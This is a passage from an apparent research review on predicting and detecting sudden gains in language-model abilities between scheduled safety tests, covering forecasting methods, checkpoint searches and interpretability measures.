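The same pattern appeared in somewhat larger language models. The researchers made 80 versions of a finished model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomly resetting the last attention layer and the output layer in each, and trained every version further. When multiple-choice exam questions made up 5% of the new training data, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the versions split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at or above chance. Above 20%, all the versions learned the format. These versions shared almost all of their original training, so they are weaker evidence about separately trained models than the addition experiments are.

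Suppose that a developer trains one model at each of five sizes, that a run either learns a skill and scores 95% or fails to learn it and scores 5%, and that the chance of learning rises steadily with size:

| Model size | Chance that a run learns the skill | Average score over many runs | One possible series of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
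| 4 | 70% | 68% | 95% |
| 5 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The average rises evenly, but the developer has a 57% chance of seeing a single clean jump from 5% to 95%, which looks just like a threshold. A second developer using the same method could easily see the jump at a different model size.

For the same reason, a clean test result applies only to the model tested. If a model of size 2 fails, another run of the same size still has a 30% chance of learning the skill. Even if ten runs all fail, the true chance could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation as for ten failed attempts at a task. A developer who retrains a model with a new seed therefore needs to test it again, even if training compute hasn't increased.

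### Abilities that fade

The abilities in the experiments so far appear and then stay, but Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found one that disappears. They gave each model eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters and had it label a ninth. During training, a model could find the answer by looking for a matching character among the eight or by memorising the label of every character. To tell the two methods apart, the researchers gave the characters new random labels in each test, so memorised labels were useless.

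The models first learned to use the examples in the prompt. With further training they gradually stopped doing so and relied on memory instead, even as their training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings saw no decline, but it stopped after 500,000 steps, while Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for up to 50 million. Making the models deeper did not reliably prevent the decline, though penalizing large parameters seemed to. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the ability also persists if the character in question exactly matches one of the examples. Whether an ability lasts can therefore depend on details of the training data that have little to do with scale.

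Language models can also lose abilities during training. In the Pythia model with 70 million parameters, Howe found that the strongest induction head's score fell from 0.93 out of 1 soon after it formed to 0.36 at 67 billion tokens. Van der Wal and colleagues saw benchmark accuracy fall between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every model size except 410 million parameters, with the largest drops in the smallest models. They link this to a known limit of small models, so it may not affect large ones.

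These declines were slow compared with the rises. By 67 billion tokens, the 70-million-parameter model had seen about 32 times as much text as when it learned to copy. Tests at every fourfold increase in training text would have fallen at least twice in between, and would probably have detected the ability while it was strong. A developer who tested only the finished model would have underestimated what some of its earlier checkpoints could do.

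### From copying to broad abilities

The Pythia results show that a language model trained on ordinary text can fully gain a skill within one doubling of compute, even when the skill is measured with a continuous score. But the skills are elementary and the models are tiny. The largest of these models used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP (by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token), less than a ten-thousandth of the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Baherwani and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

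Studies of larger models give some evidence that learning is uneven. Besides the four exam and mathematics tests with thresholds, Du and colleagues found tipping points on three BIG-Bench tasks in checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* followed models of up to 175 billion parameters and found that, at a given overall loss, models of every size were improving mainly on a similar subset of tokens, while their predictions of the other tokens stagnated or temporarily got worse. Neither study traced the changes to particular attention heads, so they don't show that the mechanism behind copying is also involved in broad abilities.

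Even when individual skills appear suddenly, a broad ability that depends on them may improve gradually or jump. If each new skill lets a model exploit a few more browser flaws, its success rate will rise gradually. If every exploit depends on the same missing skill, the success rate can jump when the model learns that skill. To tell these cases apart before the rise, a developer would have to know which skills the task requires and which ones the model still lacks.

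Training a frontier model costs so much that developers are unlikely to do it ten times to see how often a dangerous ability appears. A developer can save and test closely spaced checkpoints from its single run to see how abruptly abilities changed. But if an ability is missing, the developer still wouldn't know whether models of that size can't learn it or whether it failed to appear in that run by chance.

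## Can smaller models predict an ability that has not yet appeared?

Developers can't afford to train a frontier model ten times, but they can train many small models cheaply. If they could use the small models to predict when an ability would appear in a large one, they could schedule an extra test at that point. Such predictions already work across large differences in compute for abilities that small models partly have. Krajewski and colleagues recount that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with about 1,000 times less compute.

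Forecasting is much harder when every existing model scores zero or no better than chance, because forecasters can't tell from a flat line where it will turn upwards. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) called this problem emergence prediction in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Several proposed solutions share an approach that van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) set out in general form in *Hinted Scaling Laws*. Testers vary something other than scale, such as the number of attempts, the amount of fine-tuning or the amount of help, until small models sometimes succeed. They then extrapolate from those results back to the ordinary test.

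### Counting very rare successes

A model that fails 100 attempts may still succeed once in 20,000. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, proposed a way to measure such rates, called PassUntil. The model attempts a question until it has succeeded r times, where r is 1 or 2, and the testers divide r by the number of attempts K:

PU = r / K

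The researchers stopped at 100,000 attempts if a model had still not succeeded. They then fitted the measured rates to a curve in which N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants:

PU = exp(−c / N^α)

This has the same form as the exact-match formula from the debate over scoring. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line, ln(−ln PU) = ln c − α ln N, so testers can fit the line to results from small models and extend it to a larger one.

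Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and the other on code and general text. They fitted the line to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the success rate of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. They tried one line for the average over all questions and a separate line for each question, using the model's loss on the right answer to help with the hardest ones.

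| Test | Actual success rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline figure, a deviation of 0.05%, comes from the first row. On Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a string of emoji, the same method's forecast was 19% too high. The forecasts were still close enough to be useful, and an ordinary test of 100 attempts would probably have recorded no successes on the last two tasks.

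The forecasts covered only a small increase in compute. The researchers trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and the largest model used about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest. That range is wide enough for testing at every twofold increase in compute, but not at every fourfold increase.

More attempts would make it possible to detect an ability in smaller models, though, as with any test, they would help least with the steepest gains. Going from 100 attempts to 100,000 would reveal an ability at 13 times less compute if its transition width is 5, but only 3 times less if the width is 2. Repeated attempts at long tasks are also expensive. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at AISI's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model, so 100,000 attempts would cost $300 million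 or more. Small models are cheaper to run but need the most attempts.

A more serious problem is that success sometimes grows faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks that require models to pick up unusual patterns from examples in the prompt. Five of them showed this faster growth, which the researchers call accelerated emergence. They could fit curves to it afterwards but had not predicted it. On the other three tasks, their smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

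They suggest that a network may contain two or more mechanisms for the same task, and that a better one takes over as the network grows. Suppose that one mechanism succeeds with probability exp(−9/√C) and the other with probability exp(−100/C²), where C is compute, and that the model uses whichever is better:

| Compute | Forecast from the first three models | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
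| 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 4% | 21% |
| 16 | 11% | 68% |

The first three models lie exactly on the predicted line, so a developer would have no reason to doubt it. A fourfold increase in compute then produces a success rate six times higher than forecast. Hu and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation superficial, because they showed only that such a curve fits the results, not that the networks contain two mechanisms.

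PassUntil also needs a reliable way to check each answer and a task where guessing almost never works, so it isn't suited to multiple-choice tests.

### Fine-tuning small models on the task

Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale, and that more training examples move it further. Their method is to measure this shift and work backwards to a model with no fine-tuning. They describe scale by the model's pretraining loss L and the score by a line that is flat and then rises:

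score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before the ability appears, E is the loss at which it appears, and A sets how fast the score then climbs. With D fine-tuning examples, the point of emergence is

E(D) = k(log D)^α + c

where k, α and c are fitted constants. To predict what an ordinary model will do, the researchers set D to the handful of examples that it sees in its prompt.

They fitted this formula to checkpoints from the training of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and checked it against versions with 7 and 13 billion. At 3 billion, the model scored at or near chance on all four of their tests. The prediction counted as a success if it fell within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared, and it did so on every test. The researchers then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method still worked:

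| Test | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3× |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9× |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3× |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9× |

A developer who tested at every fourfold increase could therefore have had a warning one interval ahead on MMLU, narrowly missed one on GSM8K, and had none in time on the other two benchmarks. No result covers a sixfold interval.

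The tolerance of 0.1 nats allows a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems of which the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved at most 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear after the loss fell by about another 0.15 nats, which they estimated would take a model with 325 billion parameters. That is 4.6 times the size of the largest Llama 2 model, so at the same rate an error of 0.1 nats is nearly a threefold error in size. Their own forecast range was 250 to 500 billion parameters, and they had no larger Llama 2 model to check it against.

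The method predicts when a score will start to rise, but not how high it will be by the next test. It also requires training data for the task, often at least a few hundred examples. For a dangerous task, that means assembling material that could itself be misused. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the network or brings out an ability that is already there. If the ability is already there, a developer who publishes a model's weights should count it as present from the earlier point at which fine-tuning reveals it, because attackers can fine-tune the model too.

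### Giving small models part of the answer

In November 2026, van Adrichem and colleagues made the longest-range predictions so far by giving models hints that made tasks easier. They showed a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model that had seen the solution helped choose each word of the answer. Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it.

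The researchers fitted one S-shaped curve to scale and help together. Leaving out its adjustable floor and ceiling, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃

where p is the success rate, C is training compute and H is the amount of help. The two βs that multiply C and H give a rate of exchange between help and compute. Small models with a lot of help reveal the shape of the curve, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for a large model working alone.

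They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models trained by the same method at 12 levels of compute. Every model trained with less than 10²² FLOP solved at most 2% of the GSM8K problems. Using only models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, and help from a stronger model, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. The forecast covered a 1,000-fold increase in training compute, far more than any testing interval that a company has adopted.

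This is a strong result, but it is weaker evidence about sudden gains than the distance of the extrapolation suggests. The Delphi series has no model between 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, so the forecast would look equally good whether accuracy rose gradually or jumped within that range. The researchers also chose the form of their curve after examining results from the whole series, including the largest models, so they already knew the result they were forecasting.

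Random variation between training runs also affects the forecasts. The researchers trained most of the Delphi models three times with different seeds and averaged the results. When they used only the original seeds, their average error over nine forecasts rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Averaging improves the forecast for a typical run, but the developer's single large run may not be typical.

A frontier developer would find the method harder to use, because it may have no stronger model to serve as the helper. Delphi's helper was Llama 3.1 8B, a stronger model from another developer. In other model families, forecasts were poor when the largest of the fitted models was the helper. Hints taken from written solutions need no helper. Averaged over the two kinds of written hint, they beat the standard method on the largest model in 17 of 19 comparisons. For Delphi, though, once the distance exceeded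 tenfold, one kind gave forecasts well below the true scores and the other gave forecasts well above them.

### Going through the loss

Another approach predicts a large model's loss from its compute, then predicts its score on a task from that loss. The first step works very well. According to Marin's page for one of the Delphi models, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the largest model's loss came within 0.2% of a forecast that its developers had made with 1/300 of the training run's compute and registered in advance. For the same model, *Meta Models* (2026) reports an error of 0.032 nats when predicting from runs with at most 1/333 of its compute, well below the 0.1 nats that Snell and colleagues allowed.

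The second step, relating loss to a score, is the weak one because it requires models that have already begun to succeed, and the small Delphi models scored at chance. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, the Delphi team therefore fitted this step to models from other developers. This works only for a skill that another developer's model already has.

Krajewski and colleagues compared the two-step method with their direct law, which relates accuracy to compute without using the loss. On models larger than those used for fitting, the direct law's predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, while those from two versions of the two-step method were off by 4.4 and 4.7. The researchers attribute the two-step method's larger errors to compounding, since a small error in the predicted loss becomes a larger one in the predicted score.

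An extended version of the direct law predicts how often a model solves a programming problem within k attempts. Allowing several attempts is closer to what an attacker can do than allowing only one. When fitted to results from smaller models with at most 32 attempts, the extended law predicted the remaining HumanEval results with an average error of 2.8 points.

The direct law reaches 6.7-fold, but only once models score at least 5 points above chance. The fine-tuning method predicts when a score will start to rise but gives little information about how it will rise after that. A developer could use fine-tuning to decide when to start testing, then use the direct law to predict the next few results. None of these studies tests this combination.

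### Using other developers' models

Most developers have only a few models of their own to estimate a trend from, but hundreds of public ones exist. Ruan and colleagues used public models, assuming that models from different developers share a few underlying abilities and differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those abilities. They collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. A single factor explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three factors explained about 97%. They interpret the three as general ability, reasoning and programming.

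The method relies on two relationships:

S = θ log C + ν

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · S + α

S is a model's list of three factor scores, C is its training compute, and p is its success rate on a new task. The constants θ and ν are specific to each family of models, but β and α are the same for every family, so a developer can use other companies' models to learn how success on a task depends on the factors.

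Ruan and colleagues fitted most of their curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate for four tasks that researchers had called emergent, even though many of the smaller models scored only slightly above chance. The team published its formulas in May 2024, before some of the test models existed. Four months later, it tested the formulas on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were still good. Few other forecasts in this field have passed a test on models released afterwards.

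However, each of these predictions used the larger model's own scores on the standard tests. The team also used weaker models' results to forecast GPT-4's performance as an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, but they still needed GPT-4's scores on simpler tests. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to predict its factor scores from compute. Within a model family, the relationship between compute and factor scores is close to a straight line, but it can shift if the developer changes the training data or methods.

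The approach is therefore better suited to replacing a slow test with quick ones. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes this for tests of dangerous abilities. Trials that measure how much a model helps people to cause harm can take months, so testers would estimate the result for each minor new version from its scores on public benchmarks. They would run a new trial as a spot check or when the estimate crossed a set limit. The paper gives a formula for the estimate but does not test it.

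### When forecasts break

All these methods assume that the large model will continue the trend set by the small ones. Multiple-choice scores can break that trend because, as discussed earlier, they also depend on the wrong options. Lourie and colleagues found smooth and predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, and they also showed how easily the trend can change with the data used to measure loss. They compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. When they plotted the scores against loss on C4, the RedPajama models appeared to improve faster. When they plotted the same models' scores against loss on computer code instead, the C4 models appeared to improve faster.

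Researchers can also miss a trend because the models they study are too alike. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group of models showed no trend, but another group with a wider range of losses did. The paper suggests that better techniques may overcome some of these problems. But a developer can't check whether a task follows a trend before the ability has appeared.

The training data also affect whether an ability appears at all. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second series of models on C4 alone, the models scored at chance on code and mathematics at every compute level tested, up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. If a developer later added code to the data, forecasts from those models would miss the resulting gain. Training data can also affect when an ability appears. Snell and colleagues found that the second version of OpenLLaMA, which differed from the first only in its training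 data, gained the ability to answer MMLU questions at a higher loss than the first did. Their method predicted which version would gain the ability first, but they had to fit it separately to each.

A new training method can have the same effect. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to predict new models' abilities about six months ahead by having AI judges compare the models' written answers to questions from tests that had become too easy. The judges underestimated the mathematical ability of the reasoning models released in early 2025, which developers had trained differently from the older models used to calibrate the judges. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for developers who use forecasts to decide when to test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that differences in training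 methods often break the simple curves found in controlled experiments.

### Agents and dangerous tasks

The abilities that worry developers most, such as carrying out a long cyberattack, are harder to forecast than school mathematics. An agent has to use tools correctly over many steps, and a model that has only been pretrained usually can't. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models typically score zero on programming tasks of this kind, even after very many attempts. PassUntil would therefore have nothing to measure.

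The NVIDIA-led team tested ten models before post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a useful agent. It replayed successful attempts by stronger agents, running the task's tests after each code change to find the decisive step that made them pass. The team then put each model at that point and gave it 16 tries to finish the task. The ranking of the ten models by this score almost matched their ranking as finished agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, with a correlation of 0.988 out of 1. The correlation for HumanEval was −0.394, so a developer who relied on it would have tended to favour models that became weaker agents.

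A ranking can show which of several models has the most potential, but it doesn't predict a success rate or how much more compute a model needs. The method also requires successful attempts to replay, which human experts would have to supply for an attack that no model can yet carry out.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) predicts scores for agents that use software tools at up to 16 times the compute of the runs used to fit its formula. The formula includes features of the training data, such as how many apps the agents practise with. Its average error on the runs with the most compute was 0.029, compared with 0.171 for a formula based only on the amount of data. A testing interval defined by compute alone also leaves out what is in the training data.

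Other researchers predict agents' scores from models' release dates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 38 past models, then used release dates to predict models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons and those ratings to predict scores on agent tests. Its forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the start of 2026 was 54% for agents with little elicitation and 87% for the best. The 33-point difference comes from how well people use the models rather than when the models are released. The researchers warn that the forecasts may be too low because they leave out gains from letting models compute for longer on each task.

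Giving agents more time can also change which one does best. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with similar scores early in a long task can improve by different amounts later. A forecast of short-run performance may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent can do in a day.

None of these studies forecasts a dangerous ability from models that lack it and then checks the forecast. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try hints on safety tests, but they suggest starting an agent partway through a successful attempt, a method similar to the one Yu and colleagues used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites 2025 work by Jones and others on forecasting harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. Its main example of predicting a new capability from small models, however, is the fourfold result of Snell and colleagues.

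### Do the forecasts reach the next gate?

To be useful at a gate, a forecast must reach at least as far as the next one. The table compares the distances over which researchers have checked the main methods with the companies' old intervals of twofold, fourfold and sixfold:

| Method | Distance checked, in compute | Works while models score at or near zero? | What testers need |
|---|---|---|---|
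| Many attempts (Hu and colleagues) | 2.6× | yes, if some attempts succeed | an automatic check of each answer |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9× to 4.3× | yes | training examples for the task |
| Hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000× on one test | yes | worked solutions, and a stronger model for the longest reach |
| Direct law (Krajewski and colleagues) | 6.7× | no | models at least 5 points above chance |
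| Shared factors (Ruan and colleagues) | not comparable | only if other models score above chance | the new model's scores on other tests |

If a developer tests at every twofold increase in scale, several methods can predict an ability that hasn't yet appeared. At fourfold intervals, fine-tuning is barely enough even on the best tasks, and at sixfold intervals, only hints work. The newer half-yearly schedules could require predictions across a ninefold increase if the pace of AI progress doubled.

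A forecast with enough reach can still be badly wrong if the ability rises steeply. Suppose a forecast places the rise at twice the compute where it really happens. On the curve from the first worked example, which has a transition width of 2, a developer who expects a success rate of 1.2% at the next gate would find 50%. With a transition width of 100, the same error would turn an expected 1.2% into about 2.3%. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the abilities most likely to be missed between two tests, so a developer would do better to treat a forecast as a reason to add a test than as a reason to skip one.

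Every method that predicts a score also requires someone to choose the task in advance. These methods can help a developer predict dangerous abilities it has already identified, such as writing exploits, if it has suitable tasks and solutions. They can't help predict an ability that nobody has thought to test.

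## How can a change between two scheduled tests be detected?

When forecasts fail, a developer can find out what happened between two scheduled tests if it has kept enough checkpoints. How many it needs depends on when the change occurs. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the developers of OLMo-3-7B released a checkpoint about every 4 billion tokens, while those of Apertus-8B released one about every 210 billion. Compute doubles between the first two Apertus checkpoints, but by the end of the run, at 15 trillion tokens, the same spacing adds only 1.4%. To avoid such wide gaps early in training, *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* used a checkpoint every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that.

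Researchers don't have to save checkpoints of small networks, because they can recreate them by retraining. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recorded accuracy every 100 steps, chose which steps to recreate, and then retrained each network from the same seed up to those steps. A frontier developer could do something similar by restarting from the nearest earlier checkpoint, but only if its training process is exactly repeatable.

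### Searching by halves

Suppose that an ability is absent at one gate and strong at the next, at four times the compute. Testers can try the checkpoint in the middle. If it has the ability, the change came in the first half, and if not, in the second. They then test the middle of that half, and so on. Each test halves the range, so even very dense checkpoints need few tests:

| Growth in compute between checkpoints | Intervals between the two gates | Tests needed |
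|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 | 4 |
| 1% | 140 | 8 |
| 0.1% | 1,387 | 11 |

Baherwani and colleagues used this method to find when abilities appeared in the Pythia models. Eight tests are enough to search all 154 checkpoints of a training run.

The table assumes that every test gives a clear result. If a model's true success rate is 45%, its measured rate over ten attempts could easily fall on either side of 50%, and one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half. The simplest remedy is to make more attempts at each checkpoint. To have a 95% chance of finding a point where the success rate is within 10 percentage points of 50%, testers need about 150 attempts at each of eight checkpoints, or 1,200 in all. Making 150 attempts at all 140 checkpoints would take 21,000.

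*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (Gretta and Price, 2023) describes a more efficient method, which updates the probability of each possible location after every attempt and makes the next attempt near the middle of that distribution. In simulations, it beat simple repetition when there were at least 1,000 positions to search. With a billion positions, simple repetition needed 2.3 times as many attempts. A developer with only a few hundred checkpoints probably loses little by repeating tests, and the cost of each attempt matters more. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated that one simulated network attack costs $3,000 to $5,000. At that price, 1,200 attempts would cost $3.6 million to $6 million, so the search is better suited to short tasks or single steps of a long one.

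Halving also assumes that a model keeps an ability once it has gained it. Baherwani and colleagues checked that this was true of their tasks, but it isn't always true. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, some networks fell back below 95% accuracy long after they had grokked. On a test of logical deduction, the Pythia model with 410 million parameters reached 28% at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. If an ability appears, disappears and returns, halving will find one of the rises but not necessarily the first. If the ability appears and disappears between two gates, the results at both gates will match, so nobody will start a search.

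Regular tests between the gates solve this problem. Tests spaced 10% apart in compute can't miss an ability that lasts while compute grows by at least 10%, and about 15 such tests cover a fourfold interval. They can also alert the developer during training. A search by halves begins only after the second gate has found the ability, but it still helps the developer work out which copies were dangerous and who had access to them. It also measures how steeply the ability rose, which the developer can use to set the next testing interval.

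### Cheap tests on every checkpoint

A full assessment is too slow to repeat at every checkpoint. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to license frontier models the way regulators certify aircraft, recommends what it calls hierarchical evaluation, in which developers run the smallest tests very often, medium-sized ones less often and the full set on a regular schedule. Testing need not slow training. Benchmarks for *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a language model for European languages, ran on separate machines while training continued.

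The main weakness of quick tests is that a raw checkpoint can perform much worse than a model made from it. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models fully trained on 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints that had seen the same amount of text during a longer run. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tests and on mathematics. Developers normally lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, near the end of a run. A checkpoint from the middle has not been through that stage, but someone who stole the checkpoint could do that training themselves.

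*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2, taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens. Both scored 3.5% on school mathematics problems. After further training by reinforcement learning, the best result from the earlier checkpoint was 8.5%, and the best from the later one was 55%. The direct test did not detect an important change that happened within less than a doubling of the training text. Part of the difference may come from how the models formatted their answers, but a gate has to allow for that too, because formatting is easy to fix.

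Testers can reduce the problem by briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint before they test it. *ZGCM-1* (2026) did this with an open model for mathematics and search, using the same small set of examples each time. Between the start and end of mid-training (a stage that follows general pretraining), scores rose from 36% to 74% on a mathematics test and from 43% to 74% on a programming test. The comparison isn't exact, because the last checkpoint had one more pass through the examples than the others. Individual scores also fell at some checkpoints, which is another reason not to rely on halving alone.

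*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes a way to test agentic abilities directly in pretraining checkpoints. In a trial on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method distinguished earlier checkpoints from later ones and showed which behaviours had improved. The ranking of models also stayed the same after light fine-tuning.

### Testing more often near the frontier

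A developer could test more often where a surprise would matter most. Hillebrandt (2023), in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, proposed that automatic tests become more frequent as a run approaches the performance of the best existing model. He suggested shortening the intervals exponentially after 10²² FLOP and stopping training automatically if a test showed a discontinuity or if early results suggested that the model would far exceed the frontier. Under his proposal, a developer using a new algorithm or data set would first train with much less compute than the frontier model used, then pause to see how much performance had improved.

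The reasoning is sound, since developers have more experience with abilities that existing models already have. But his starting point of 10²² FLOP is now a thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so a developer would have to set it relative to its own latest model. He also doesn't work out how often to test once the run has passed the frontier. If a developer tests at 50%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75% of the previous model's effective compute, the last interval is an increase of about 7%. Going back to wider intervals after passing the frontier would defeat the purpose, but keeping the 7% spacing up to four times the previous model's compute would take 21 more tests.

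Automatic stopping also risks false alarms. A developer that runs 20 tests at each of 50 checkpoints makes 1,000 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of showing a jump when nothing has changed, about 50 will show a false one. Hillebrandt recommends a statistical correction, but it requires stronger evidence of a jump, which makes small early jumps harder to detect.

### Stating expected abilities in advance

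*Certified Safe* proposes a different kind of trigger, called checkpoint capability estimation. Before it could start training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer would have to predict the model's benchmark scores at a series of checkpoints. Each prediction would include a tolerance range and supporting evidence, such as scaling laws or results from earlier models. The regulator would decide whether the predictions were reasonable and base the required safety and security measures on them.

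During training, the developer would test each checkpoint, using fine-tuning and similar methods to bring out its abilities. What happened next would depend on the results:

- If a score fell outside its range, the developer would revise its later predictions.
- If the new predictions were much higher, it would have to strengthen safety and security.
- In extreme cases, the regulator could force a pause. One example is a model that matches the best existing ones a third of the way through training and is expected to improve much more.

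Comparing scores with predictions can give a warning before a model reaches a dangerous level. A score far above its prediction would show that the developer doesn't understand how the run is going, even if the model's abilities were still harmless. The scheme also discourages inaccurate predictions, because a developer that predicts too high a score adds unnecessary safeguards and one that predicts too low a score risks a pause.

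*Certified Safe* would allow wide tolerance ranges for unusual models, but most sudden gains would fall within a range of 5% to 70% and go unflagged. The proposal also acknowledges that predictions based on scaling laws won't necessarily reveal future emergent abilities. If an ability is still at zero, the developer would keep predicting zero until a checkpoint scored higher. The failed prediction would make that result hard to ignore, but the developer would not detect the ability any earlier.

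### Progress inside the network

Behavioural tests can find an ability only once it affects what a model does. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs inside networks, and grokking is where they have understood them best. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. They then worked out how the finished network did it. It turns each number into an angle, as on a clock face, and adds the angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of the form

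cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is one of five frequencies. A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the terms all reach their maximum together only when c is the right answer.

The researchers used this to build two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the ability itself seems absent. For restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output and measured its performance. For excluded loss, they removed those frequencies and measured its performance on the training examples. A network that has only memorised its examples hardly uses the frequencies, so removing them barely worsens its performance.

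The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it still performed poorly on new pairs, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the mechanism for addition was already forming. Its performance on new pairs improved suddenly only after pass 9,400, as it discarded what it had memorised. Training compute increased 6.7-fold between passes 1,400 and 9,400, so if tests were run at every fourfold increase, at least one would fall in that period.

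But no tester could have used these measures at the time, because the researchers found the five frequencies by studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that this is typical of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the transition will come. They could see the mechanism growing but did not know how much of it was needed.

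### Measuring how degenerate a solution is

The local learning coefficient doesn't require knowledge of the mechanism. It measures how degenerate a network's current solution is, which means how freely its parameters can vary without making the loss worse. Consider all the nearby settings of the parameters whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current one. As ε shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks roughly in proportion to

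ε^λ

where λ is the local learning coefficient. If ε becomes ten times smaller, the volume becomes 10 times smaller when λ is 1 but 1,000 times smaller when λ is 3. A low λ therefore means a more degenerate, and in that sense simpler, solution. To estimate it, researchers move the parameters randomly around their current values, with a pull towards low loss and back towards the start, and measure how much the loss rises on average.

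Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training at the points where the curve briefly levelled off, then looked for what had changed in each stage:

| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | learned which token tends to follow the current one |
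| 900 to 6,500 | began to use word order and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| after 17,000 | no significant change found |

Similar stages appeared in runs with other seeds. During the second stage, the heads that would later do the copying had begun to work together before the model's output or the heads' attention patterns visibly changed.

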